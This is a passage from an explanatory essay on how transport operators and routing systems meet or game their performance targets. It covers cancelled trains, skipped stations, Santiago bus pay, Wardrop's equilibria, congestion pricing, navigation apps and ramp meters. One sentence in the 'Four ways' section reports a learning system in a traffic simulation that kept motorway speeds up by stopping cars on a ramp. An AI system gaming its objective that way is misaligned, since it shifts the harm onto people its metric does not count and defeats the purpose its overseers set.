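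Deutsche Bahn already has a measure that takes cancellations into account. Its *Development in the year under review* defines whole-journey punctuality as the share of passengers who arrive less than 15 minutes late on the long-distance journey they booked, allowing for cancelled trains, missed connections and the alternative routes they could take. The 2025 result was still better than the figure for trains, at 65.5 per cent compared with 60.1 per cent, presumably because the time limit is longer. The company says it chose 15 minutes with competition from coaches and airlines in mind. The minister's 70 per cent seems to refer to the train figure, since he told the committee that punctuality stood at just under 60 per cent.

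Regional rail authorities in Germany handle cancellations in different ways. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the Kompetenzcenter Integraler Taktfahrplan NRW, which monitors service quality, rates them separately from punctuality. This is fair if readers see both ratings, but a bonus based on only one would bring the problem back. *Zuverlässigkeit und Pünktlichkeit 2022*, from the Berlin-Brandenburg transport association VBB, counts a train as cancelled if it is more than 59 minutes late or its delay is longer than the interval between trains on the line. On a half-hourly line, a train 31 minutes late therefore counts as cancelled. Passengers might well agree, since the next train should have come by then. But if an operator using this rule also excluded cancelled trains from its punctuality figure, that figure would omit its longest delays.

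### Santiago's war for the fare

In the early 2000s, most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, were paid per passenger, while some received a fixed wage. Ryan Johnson, David Reiley and Juan Carlos Muñoz compared the two groups in *The War for the Fare*, named after the local term for drivers' competition for passengers.

Their comparison depends on how evenly buses arrive. On a frequent route, most people turn up without looking at a timetable. If they arrive at random and can board the first bus that comes:

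average wait = sum of (gap × gap) ÷ (2 × sum of gaps)

With a bus every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, there are still six buses an hour, but the average wait is 8.2 minutes, because far more people arrive during the long gaps than during the short ones.

Buses tend to bunch like this without anyone intending it. A late bus has more people to pick up at each stop and takes longer to load, so it falls further behind, while the bus behind it has fewer to pick up and catches up. Drivers paid per passenger, unlike those on a fixed wage, lose income when they follow closely behind another bus, because it has just collected most of the customers. They therefore have a reason to drop back or overtake. In Santiago, people known as *sapos* stood at bus stops, wrote down when each bus passed and sold the times to later drivers, who used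 them to judge the gap ahead.

Johnson and colleagues found that passengers waited about 10 per cent longer on routes where drivers earned a fixed wage than on routes where they were paid per passenger (for example, five and a half minutes rather than five). But drivers paid per passenger also drove more aggressively and had about 67 per cent more accidents per kilometre than drivers on a fixed wage. Nobody assigned the two kinds of pay at random, so differences between the companies or their routes may explain part of either gap.

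Passengers waiting at the stop benefited, and the drivers did not need to falsify anything. But drivers earned more by collecting another fare and lost little by driving dangerously, so much of the harm fell on the people on board and on others using the street. A city that looked only at waiting times would have judged the scheme a success.

Santiago replaced this arrangement in 2007 with a citywide system, Transantiago, that ended the race between drivers. Its first contracts guaranteed the companies much of their income regardless of how many passengers they carried, so the companies had less reason to send out every bus they could or to make sure drivers stopped for everyone. New contracts in 2012 made the companies' income depend more on passenger numbers again, but this time the incentive applied directly to the companies rather than to each driver.

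### Paying for regular buses

Contracts can also reward regularity directly. Navarro (2025) found that regularity improved by 16 per cent after a further reform of Santiago's bus system in 2022. This is good evidence that operators can improve service in response to a reform. Regularity affects only the part of the wait that uneven gaps cause, so waits did not necessarily fall by 16 per cent. In the example with gaps of 2 and 18 minutes, perfectly regular buses would cut the average wait from 8.2 to 5 minutes.

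Singapore's Land Transport Authority introduced a scheme in 2014 that focuses on those 3.2 minutes. Its measure for frequent buses is excess wait time:

excess wait time = actual average wait − average wait if buses kept their scheduled gaps

The authority sets a baseline excess wait time for each route, then pays the operator if the actual figure is lower and penalizes it if the figure is higher. The amount depends on the size of the difference, so operators have less reason to concentrate on a few buses that are just over a limit.

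Punctuality and excess wait time can give opposite results for the same service. If buses are scheduled every ten minutes and each runs exactly six minutes late, a punctuality measure with a five-minute limit gives a score of zero. Excess wait time is also zero, which is the best possible score, because the buses still come ten minutes apart and people at the stop don't notice the delay.

Operators also gain nothing on this measure from the German manoeuvre. Suppose six buses an hour run evenly and the operator cancels one. Two ten-minute gaps become one of twenty minutes, and the average wait over the hour rises from 5 minutes to about 6.7. The cancellation affects the result because the measure uses the time between the buses that did arrive. Skipping a stop has the same effect if someone measures the gaps at that stop.

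Operators can still game excess wait time to some extent. If buses arrive evenly every 12 minutes on a route with a ten-minute timetable, excess wait time is one minute. If the operator rewrites the timetable so that buses are due every 12 minutes, excess wait time falls to zero, though passengers wait as long as before. The authority therefore has to control the timetable as well as the payments. The formula also leaves out the extra wait for people who can't board the first bus because it is full. And a driver who holds a bus for two minutes to even out the gaps delays everyone already on board. With 40 passengers, that adds a total of 80 minutes of travel time, which the formula also leaves out. The benefit to people waiting farther along may or may not justify that delay.

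### Four ways to improve the figure

The operators in these cases changed different things to meet their targets, so an outsider would need to look at different evidence to notice each change.

| Move | Example | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the case from the count | Cancelling a late train, as *Der Spiegel* alleged | A count of every scheduled train or booked journey |
| Shift the harm to where nobody measures | Skipping stations in Melbourne; racing for fares in Santiago | Records from stops along the route, and accident records |
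| Relabel the cause | Describing an avoidable delay as beyond the operator's control | Independent records of what caused each delay |
| Loosen the schedule | Adding minutes to a timetable, or widening the scheduled gap between buses | Actual journey times and waits, compared over several years |

An operator can combine these methods. If the chats about the Munich train were accurate, the company both dropped a late train from the count and relabelled the cause. The Auditor-General did not report that Metro Trains Melbourne had relabelled its delays, but the company had a reason to, because its contract did not penalise it for delays beyond its control. Automated systems can also shift harm. In one traffic simulation, a learning system kept motorway speeds up by stopping cars on a ramp.

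Loosening the schedule is the hardest of these to judge, because a little slack often helps passengers. Deutsche Bahn expects a package of measures to add 1.5 percentage points to long-distance punctuality in 2026. The package includes a "buffer minute" in the schedule, higher top speeds on some lines and better handling of bottlenecks. If the extra minute absorbs small delays before they spread, people changing trains will miss fewer connections and may get home sooner. But passengers will gain nothing from it if trains run exactly as they did before and a few late ones are now counted as on time.

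Metro's under-reporting of late trains was cruder than any of these tactics, because the company's records were wrong and surveyors with watches could catch the errors. When an operator skips a station, cancels a train or pads a timetable, every recorded arrival time can still be correct. The surveyors in Melbourne could have confirmed that a train reached its destination on time without learning that it had skipped four stations where passengers were waiting.

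## Minimising total travel time and sending some drivers the long way

Melbourne's late trains skipped stations to meet a punctuality target. An operator trying to minimise passengers' total travel time would also skip stations when the people on board saved more time than other passengers lost. Traffic theorists have studied the same trade-off on roads since the 1950s. The traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time often puts some drivers on a slower route than they would choose, because this frees space for other drivers.

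### Wardrop's two criteria

Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, described two ways traffic might divide among alternative routes. Under the first, known as user equilibrium, all the routes in use take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. Wardrop thought this quite likely in practice, since drivers would keep switching until nobody could save time by changing. Under the second, known as the system optimum, the average journey time is as low as possible.

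Suppose 100 drivers travel from a suburb to the city and can choose between two roads. Road one is short but clogs easily, so it takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Road two is long and wide and always takes 24 minutes. In the user equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching roads, everyone uses road one and the journey takes 20 minutes.

To find the system optimum, let x be the share of drivers on road one:

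average time = x × 20x + (1 − x) × 24 = 20x² − 24x + 24

The average travel time is lowest where its slope, 40x − 24, is zero, so x is 0.6. Sixty drivers then take 12 minutes and the other forty take 24, for an average of 16.8. Compared with equilibrium, the sixty each save eight minutes and the forty each take four minutes longer.

The 40x in the slope has two equal parts. One more driver on road one spends 20x minutes travelling and adds another 20x minutes in total to the trips of the drivers already there. Drivers consider only their own travel time, so too many of them use road one.

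The optimum won't last by itself. Any of the forty drivers could move to road one and cut their journey from 24 minutes to just over 12. Others would follow, slowing road one, until all 100 were back on it. To hold traffic at the optimum, somebody has to direct drivers, pay them or charge them.

Wardrop worked through a hypothetical case with three routes and found that the second criterion had only a small advantage. He acknowledged that drivers care about comfort and the state of the road as well as time.

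### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at user equilibrium to total travel time at the system optimum. In the example it is 20 ÷ 16.8, or about 1.19. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) surveys the mathematical results on it. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) showed that it cannot exceed 4/3, however large the network, if the travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Two roads are enough to reach that limit. If road two took 20 minutes, the optimum would put half the drivers on each road, and the average would fall from 20 minutes to 15.

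Real roads slow down more abruptly. Engineers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, usually with an exponent of four:

travel time = free-flow time × (1 + α × (flow ÷ capacity)^β)

The engineer chooses the constants α and β. With a high β, traffic flows well until the road is nearly full and then slows sharply. If road one took 20x⁴ minutes and road two took 20, the optimum would cut the average travel time from 20 minutes to 9.3, a ratio of 2.15. The ratio has no upper limit as the curves get steeper.

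The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example of this waste in 1968. Suppose drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has one road that always takes 60 minutes and one that slows with traffic, taking 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. The road that slows with traffic comes first on one route and last on the other. Drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

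The city then builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now use both of the roads that clog and avoid both of the 60-minute ones. Each driver gains by doing so, whatever the others do, until everyone is on the same path. The journey then takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes, half an hour longer than before the link was built. Nobody can save time by going back to the old routes, because they now take 120 minutes too.

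Braess's paradox is the easy case for central control, because a controller that minimised total travel time would leave the link empty and all the drivers would be better off.

### Who loses at the optimum

With two roads, the outcome for individuals depends on how slow the alternative is. The table varies the time on road two and leaves road one unchanged. At equilibrium every driver takes 20 minutes in all four cases.

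| Time on road two | Drivers in 100 sent there | Time on road one | Average time | Loss for each driver sent to road two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | None |
| 24 minutes | 40 | 12 minutes | 16.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 25 | 15 minutes | 18.75 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 38 minutes | 5 | 19 minutes | 19.95 minutes | 18 minutes |

The largest individual losses come with the smallest overall gains. In the last row, 95 drivers save one minute each and five lose 18 minutes each, for a net saving of five minutes. Few traffic managers would think this worthwhile, but a controller that minimises total travel time would do it.

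Roughgarden, in *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, uses a similar pair of roads and calls the drivers on the slow one "martyrs". He proved that with straight-line delays and a single origin and destination, no driver's journey at the optimum takes more than twice as long as at equilibrium. At the optimum, one more driver must add the same amount to total travel time on every route in use, since otherwise moving somebody would reduce the total. With straight-line delays, that amount is at least the driver's own travel time and at most double it. If one journey took more than twice the equilibrium time, the common amount would also be more than twice that time, so every other journey would take longer than at equilibrium. Total travel time would then be higher than at equilibrium, so the pattern could not be the optimum.

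If delay rises with a higher power of traffic, the limit is that power plus one, so with the fourth power a driver's journey could take up to five times as long.

### Limiting the detour

These are worst cases, and an ordinary city might be far from them. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, calculated both patterns for networks in Berlin, Chicago, Winnipeg and Sioux Falls. They also tried a compromise that minimises total travel time but forbids long detours.

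The compromise needs a baseline for judging whether a detour is long. Actual travel times are awkward to use because they depend on routes that the program has yet to choose. The researchers first used free-flow times, but in the Berlin district of Neukölln any limit tighter than 40 per cent then produced more total travel time than user equilibrium. They switched to the times that each route would take at equilibrium. The equilibrium pattern always satisfies such a limit, so in theory the compromise can never produce more total travel time than letting drivers choose their own routes.

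The table compares the system optimum with a limit of 2 per cent. The last two columns give the increase in travel time over equilibrium that only one driver in a hundred exceeds.

| Network | Total time saved at optimum | Total time saved with 2% limit | Increase at optimum | Increase with 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 13.3% | 8.9% | 25.0% | 11.7% |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 8.6% | 5.9% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
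| Berlin, whole city | 4.2% | 2.6% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Chicago, simplified | 2.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Winnipeg | 1.9% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Sioux Falls | 3.3% | 2.6% | 16.9% | 18.4% |

In most of these networks the limit keeps well over half of the saving and greatly reduces the worst losses, but in Sioux Falls it did not help the drivers who lost the most. Small differences mean little, because the program stopped once it was within 0.5 per cent of the best answer, and even its equilibrium runs show increases of 3 to 6 per cent in the last measure.

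In Neukölln, about 80 per cent of drivers spent less time on the road than at equilibrium. At the optimum, 4.6 per cent of drivers took at least 10 per cent longer than at equilibrium, and the limit cut this to 0.3 per cent. But drivers are more likely to compare themselves with others making the same trip that day than with an equilibrium they never see. Even with a nominal limit of 2 per cent, one driver in a hundred took over 30 per cent longer than the fastest driver on the same trip. The limit applies to a proxy that only roughly matches travel time.

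*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) uses the more natural limit, a maximum ratio between the actual travel times of people making the same trip, and adds prices to enforce the result. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) replaces the worst case with an average. An average suits a city that wants to know how common the problem is, but the five drivers in the 38-minute example would barely affect it. Other fairness formulas, and the similar problem at ramp meters, fall under the question of who should wait.

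Jahn and colleagues state that they assume steady traffic and drivers who all follow instructions. They wanted a limit on detours because they doubted that many people would give up a short route for the good of the community.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Economists have an older way to reach the optimum that doesn't require drivers to obey routing instructions. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, call it marginal cost pricing, in which each driver pays a toll equal to the delay they cause everyone else.

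At the optimum in the 24-minute example, one more driver on road one delays the other sixty by a total of 12 minutes. If drivers value their time at 25 cents a minute, the toll for that delay is $3. Road one then takes 12 minutes and costs $3, which drivers consider equivalent to 24 minutes on road two. Nobody has a reason to switch, so the 60–40 split holds, with forty drivers choosing the slower road.

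Before the city spends the revenue, every driver is worse off than at equilibrium. Those on road two spend 24 minutes instead of 20, and for those on road one, the travel time and charge together are equivalent to 24 minutes. The whole gain is in the $180 that the city collects. If it returned $1.80 to each of the 100 drivers, each would be better off than at equilibrium by the equivalent of 3.2 minutes. If it spent the money on something they didn't want, they would be right to complain that the charge had left them worse off.

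The calculation is less reassuring if drivers value their time differently, the case studied in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2002). Someone on a low wage is more likely to lose 12 minutes to save $3, so the toll tends to sort drivers by income, with richer people on the fast road. An equal rebate helps poorer drivers more than richer ones, but only if the city pays it.

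Setting the right toll is also hard. The delay that one car causes changes from minute to minute and can spread several junctions back. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes a project that aimed to reduce fuel use by building this delay into navigation. The exact figure was too difficult to calculate in real time, so the researcher used an approximation.

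### New York's charge

New York City has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 2025. The charge for a passenger car is $9 a day between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends, and 75 per cent less at other times. This is a crude version of the economists' toll, because the charge is the same at 11 a.m. as when afternoon traffic is worst, and a driver who circles all day pays no more than one who parks at once.

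The best estimate of the effects of New York's congestion charge comes from Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, used Google Maps trip data to compare New York with a combination of other large US cities, which stood in for New York without the charge. They estimated that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent overall. The increase was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the streets were faster.

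Cook and colleagues found that the charge also made roads outside the zone faster, although many people had expected it to push traffic onto them. Most cars bound for the zone use those roads too, so they sped up when fewer people drove in. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent on the tunnels and other main approaches, and by between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent on trips that never touched the zone, depending on how far away they were. Each driver on those outside trips gains very little, but there are so many such trips that they account for most of the benefit to drivers. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, put the total at $14.3 million a week or more, not counting anything the revenue buys.

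Cook and colleagues estimate that trips into the zone became 3.7 per cent faster and trips out of it 6.2 per cent faster. A driver who pays the $9 charge and used to spend an hour travelling each way therefore saves between five and six minutes a day, at a price of nearly $100 an hour. Most drivers presumably don't value their time that highly. Unless they benefit from the better public transport that the revenue is meant to fund, they lose, and so do some of those who gave up driving. Resources' *We need to know more about who benefits* makes the political point that the drivers who pay can see exactly what the charge costs them, while the benefits are spread thinly.

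Other measures seem to conflict on whether traffic has improved. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that fewer vehicles now enter the zone than in the charge's first year. The city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds has fallen, while the state's before-and-after figures have risen. A year-to-year comparison of taxi speeds also reflects other changes, such as roadworks or more deliveries. Cook and colleagues ask how fast traffic would have been without the charge, which is the better question for judging the policy, though taxis can still be slow even if the charge has helped.

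The charge has improved air quality less than its supporters hoped. *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) describes the city health department's study of the first year. Pollution stayed the same or fell slightly, and it did not rise near the highways outside the zone, including the Cross Bronx Expressway, where planners had expected lorries to divert. Ambulances seem to have benefited more. *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that their total travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent. The fire department had also begun sending patients to the nearest hospital at about that time, which would have shortened trips anyway, but the study used a comparison across the zone's boundary to separate the two effects.

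### Navigation apps and local streets

Navigation apps push traffic towards the user equilibrium. Before they existed, many drivers stayed on a jammed motorway because they didn't know the back streets. According to an essay on urbanNext, the navigation app Waze set out in 2009 to save drivers five minutes on every trip and later adopted the aim of eliminating traffic. These objectives differ because an app can save a few users five minutes each by showing them an empty shortcut, but the shortcut fills up once everyone has the app.

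Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, finds that such routing spreads congestion through the network. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) estimates where that congestion goes in the San Francisco Bay Area. When every driver in the simulation rerouted around jams, about 7,000 kilometres of local road gained traffic. Three-quarters of that length received fewer than six extra vehicles over the whole morning peak, which residents would hardly notice. But 440 kilometres were filled to more than three-quarters of their capacity, and 110 of those had not been congested before. San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, Oakland and Fremont were the worst affected.

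Neither of Wardrop's criteria accounts for the people who live on those streets. If a shortcut past a school saves a driver two minutes, traffic can use it under both the equilibrium and the optimum, because both are based on travel time and leave out noise and danger. A city that wants fewer cars there has to make the street slower, close it to through traffic or include the harm in the objective.

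In the Bay Area simulation, drivers also lost only about half as much time at a true user equilibrium as when everyone rerouted. The apps in the model reacted to current conditions, so they could send many drivers to the same clear road before the extra traffic showed up in the data. At equilibrium, drivers have already adjusted to one another.

Apps can also concentrate traffic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports simulations in which some drivers follow commercial navigation services and the rest choose routes from rough knowledge of the city. The routes the services suggest are 68 to 97 per cent similar to one another. When many drivers use the services, traffic uses fewer roads in total, because drivers who would have chosen different routes now take similar ones. This can occur alongside the effect Cabannes describes if the apps move drivers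 off the motorway and onto the same few side streets.

### When one company steers part of the traffic

A city that wants the system optimum would need to control nearly every driver. A navigation company or robotaxi operator controls only some of the cars, and it must also decide whose time to count. Suppose a company routes 30 of the 100 drivers in the 24-minute example, and the other 70 choose for themselves.

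| What the company minimises | Its cars on road two | Average for its customers | Time for other drivers | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own journey | 0 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Its customers' total time | 5 | 19.8 minutes | 19 minutes | 19.25 minutes |
| Everyone's total time | 30 | 24 minutes | 14 minutes | 17 minutes |

If the company counts only its own customers' travel time, it still sends five of them the long way, because they would hold up the other 25 on the shorter route. Those five lose four minutes each so that the average customer saves ten seconds. Outsiders gain more than customers do. If the company counts everyone's travel time, its customers have the slowest journeys in the city and would have good reason to use a rival.

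Human drivers can also cancel out the company's efforts. Suppose road two takes 18 minutes instead of 24. At equilibrium, 90 drivers use road one, ten use road two and they all take 18 minutes. If a company with ten cars moves them all to road two, travel times stay the same, because other drivers switch to road one until it again takes 18 minutes. A company with 30 cars could reduce total travel time by moving them all to road two. Even if the other 70 drivers all used road one, it would take only 14 minutes, and the company's customers would be no slower than before.

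*Congestion-aware Routing and Rebalancing of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems in Mixed Traffic* (2020) models this kind of interaction for a driverless taxi fleet that also has to reposition its empty cars. Its networks are small, with eight junctions for eastern Massachusetts and 28 for New York, so its results are weak evidence of how a whole city would respond.

A company might reduce total travel time without asking much of its customers. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated a central routing scheme for five cities and varied how much weight it gave to the delay each driver causes others. A moderate weight was enough to save a significant amount of time overall. This agrees with the Berlin results, where much of the gain was available with short detours. In *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic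 Trip Equity*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) included equity in the routing guidance. In their simulation of 1,000 vehicles in Boston, their equity measure improved by about 11.4 per cent compared with sending everyone by the shortest route.

### Google's experiment on real drivers

Google has tried a mild form of this on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten US cities. In each city the researchers picked about 100 often-congested stretches of road and made Google Maps treat them as slower or less desirable than they were. The app then preferred other routes if they took a similar time and used similar types of road, which should have kept most motorway traffic out of residential streets. For six months the researchers switched each whole city between the altered and normal versions from day to day. The altered version changed the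 route of fewer than 2 per cent of trips.

Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen stretches. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, they rose by about 0.35 per cent, or 0.5 per cent at the busiest times. The method is strong because it compares the same streets with and without the change and counts the roads that gained traffic. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes the news site SFGate, adds that speeds rose by about 4.6 per cent where the researchers targeted highways, as in Los Angeles, and that travel times fell by 0.7 per cent.

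The travel-time figure matters more than the speeds, because diverted drivers may go farther. In 1952 Wardrop gave the example of Slough, west of London, where a new one-way system raised the average speed by 10 per cent but increased the distance travelled by 21 per cent, so journeys took 10 per cent longer. Google's averages suggest that trips did not take longer overall, though they do not show how many minutes the diverted drivers lost.

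Day-to-day switching also can't reveal induced demand, because people don't have time to change their habits. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the researchers, told SFGate that because of induced demand "you cannot be too successful", which is a reason to expect modest gains from route guidance alone. New York's charge is better protected against returning traffic, because drivers have to keep paying it.

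In the Berlin calculations, every driver knowingly used a system designed to reduce total travel time, whereas Google's users had opened an app that normally looks for their own fastest route. Google declined to comment when SFGate asked whether it had told the cities or the diverted drivers about the experiment.

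## Who waits so that the average improves

Whoever writes an objective for a network decides how much weight each person's time gets, and anyone left out gets none. Google's researchers included the roads that received the cars they diverted, but for years the formula for the ramp meters in Minneapolis and St Paul left out the drivers waiting at the meters.

### How holding cars back lets more through

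A ramp meter can increase the number of cars a freeway carries because a jammed merge lets fewer cars through than a nearly full one. *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity* (Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad, 2005) reports this effect from video of Freeway 805 in San Diego. One morning in October 2003, about 9,600 vehicles an hour passed through the merge until 16 vehicles collected on a short stretch of the lane nearest the ramp. Drivers changed lanes to avoid the slow traffic, which spread the queue across the whole freeway, and the flow fell to 8,700 vehicles an hour.

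The researchers then cut the ramp flow from 740 vehicles an hour to 400 for short periods. The freeway queue cleared within a quarter of an hour, and when they let the ramp return to 740, the freeway went back to 9,600 vehicles an hour. Holding back 340 vehicles an hour on the ramp had recovered 900 an hour, though on that day the recovery lasted only four minutes. It lasted longer on other days, but all the metering tests were at one merge.

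*Ramp Metering and the Capacity of Active Freeway Bottlenecks* compares 27 bottlenecks in Minnesota over seven weeks with meters and seven without. With meters, the busy period before a queue formed lasted 73 per cent longer, and the flow during it was 2 per cent higher. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from delaying the queue.

### A formula without the queue

Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, describe how the old Minnesota system worked. It divided each freeway into zones that ended at a bottleneck and tried to balance the traffic entering and leaving each one:

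traffic allowed from metered ramps = exits + bottleneck capacity + spare room − traffic arriving on the freeway − traffic from unmetered ramps

Suppose a freeway zone has no spare room, 1,000 vehicles an hour leave at its exits, and its bottleneck can carry 6,000 an hour. If 5,500 vehicles an hour arrive along the freeway and 300 from unmetered ramps, the meters can admit 1,200. If 1,500 drivers an hour want to use the metered ramps, the queues grow by 300 vehicles an hour. The formula does not account for how long those drivers have already waited.

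By the late 1990s, waits at some ramps exceeded 20 minutes, according to Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), a history by the transport researcher David Levinson. In 1999 the state's chief ramp-meter engineer told a Minneapolis newspaper that drivers with no faster alternative should "change jobs or change houses". Levinson writes that the engineers didn't consider ramp delay an important measure, because they were confident the meters reduced total delay. They also expected a shutdown to be catastrophic. Dick Day, a state senator from outside the metered area, campaigned to turn the meters off, and in 2000 the legislature ordered an experiment.

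### Eight weeks without meters

MnDOT, the state transport department, hired the consultants Cambridge Systematics to measure the effects. They collected data on four freeway corridors for five weeks with the meters running normally (*Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation*, 2001). MnDOT then switched off all of its roughly 430 meters from 16 October to 8 December. The consultants ignored the first week, while drivers adjusted, and collected data for another five. The table gives their averages for the peak periods.

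| | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph |
| Time to drive the freeway stretch, about nine miles | 10.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Typical variation in that time (standard deviation) | 2.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Time on the ramp | 2.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Vehicles on each freeway per peak period | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Crashes on all metered freeways | 261 | 476 |

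Without meters, throughput in the heaviest traffic, measured as the total distance driven by all vehicles, fell by 14 per cent. The parallel roads in the study gained almost no traffic, so the missing drivers probably travelled at other times or used unmonitored streets.

The raw crash figures exaggerate the effect, because crashes rise every autumn as the days shorten and the weather worsens. From the pattern in 1998 and 1999, the consultants expected 377 crashes in the second period even with meters. The actual number was 26 per cent higher. The seasonal adjustment is based on only two earlier years, but the types of crash also suggest that the lack of meters contributed to the increase. Sideswipes tripled, as one would expect when cars arrive at a merge in bunches.

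The effect on total travel time was much smaller. Cambridge Systematics calculated that, on an average corridor, meters saved freeway drivers about 590 hours in each peak period but delayed drivers on the ramps by 516 hours. The net saving was about 73 hours, or roughly 2 per cent of total travel time.

Cambridge Systematics valued the meters' benefits across the region at $40 million a year. Saved travel time accounted for only $0.25 million of that. More predictable journeys were worth $25.4 million and avoided crashes $18.2 million. Lower emissions added to the total, and higher fuel use reduced it. The engineers were right that the meters were worth having, but their usual argument, that meters reduce total travel time, was the weakest part of the case.

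### Who gained and who waited

A driver who waited at an average ramp and then drove the full nine miles took 13.4 minutes with meters and 13.5 without. Someone who joined the same freeway before the metered area began saved almost two and a half minutes without waiting at a meter. Only 54 per cent of peak travellers in the corridors regularly encountered a working meter. The rest included people from the outer suburbs and those using carpool lanes that bypassed the queue.

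Ramp meters were worst for short trips, because drivers waited just as long however far they went afterwards. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found that meters on Highway 169 made trips of more than three exits faster and shorter trips slower. According to Cambridge Systematics, the known disadvantages of metering include burdening people who live near city centres and encouraging longer trips. Metering can therefore favour the long drives that California's distance measure is meant to discourage.

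Opinions followed the same pattern. Drivers who lived farthest out were the most likely to think traffic had worsened during the shutdown, and the least likely to want the shutdown to continue. In the corridors, support for changing how the meters worked rose from about 60 to 70 per cent, while support for returning to the old system fell from about 20 to 10 per cent. Support for getting rid of the meters stayed at about 20 per cent. Driving on unmetered freeways seems to have persuaded people that they wanted meters with shorter queues.

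### The four-minute limit

In 2002 MnDOT began introducing a system that monitors the queues. MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives the new limits on waiting as four minutes on local ramps and two on ramps between freeways. The aim was still to get as much traffic as possible through the freeway, but now within those limits. Such limits set a minimum level of service that the system must provide even if the average suffers.

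Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the old and new systems on two freeways, using traffic from six days in autumn 2000. The table shows the longest waits on one of those days at four of the 17 ramps they modelled on Highway 169.

| Ramp | Longest wait, old system | Longest wait, new system |
|---|---|---|
| Highway 55 westbound | 22.2 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Betty Crocker Drive | 14.8 minutes | 1.0 minute |
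| Excelsior Boulevard | 11.5 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Highway 7 | 8.4 minutes | 7.6 minutes |

Total waiting on the ramps fell by about four-fifths that day. But the average wait at the Highway 7 ramp doubled, and its share of all ramp delay rose from about 3 per cent to 31 per cent. Waits exceeded the limit at three ramps, while at others the longest wait was so far below it that the system could have held cars longer.

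With the limit on waits, total travel time on the freeway and ramps was between 6 and 51 per cent higher than under the old system on the six days. It was even slightly higher than with no meters at all, although freeway traffic stopped less often, which probably makes crashes less likely. The researchers thought that better settings, and some compromise on the maximum wait, could reverse much of the increase.

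These figures probably overstate how much travel time the limit added on real roads. By these figures, the old system reduced total travel time by about 5 to 10 per cent compared with no metering on two of the days on Highway 169, but in the shutdown experiment the reduction was about 2 per cent on other freeways. If the old system saved less time than it did in the simulation, there was less to lose by changing it.

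### Pedestrians at signals

A controller that minimises vehicle delay could count the time a driver spends stuck on a ramp, but it doesn't count the time a pedestrian spends waiting to cross. Leaving pedestrians out can greatly affect the signal's timing, because long cycles suit cars and short ones suit people on foot.

Each time a signal changes, several seconds pass in which nobody moves. If a junction loses ten seconds per cycle, a 60-second cycle wastes a sixth of the hour and a 120-second cycle a twelfth. At a busy junction, engineers who want to reduce vehicle delay therefore tend to lengthen the cycle. For pedestrians who arrive at random and obey the signal:

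average wait = (cycle − walk time)² ÷ (2 × cycle)

Walk time is the part of the signal cycle in which pedestrians may start to cross. If it is ten seconds, they wait about 50 seconds on average with the long cycle and 21 with the short one. Someone who has to cross two roads, or stop at an island halfway, may wait twice.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles carrying 1,200 people pass through each hour, 400 pedestrians use the crossing, and the short cycle would add eight seconds to each vehicle's journey. People in vehicles would lose 9,600 seconds in total, and pedestrians would save about 11,800. A controller that counts only vehicles will choose the long cycle, while one that counts everybody's delay equally will choose the short one, and would do so with as few as 325 pedestrians.

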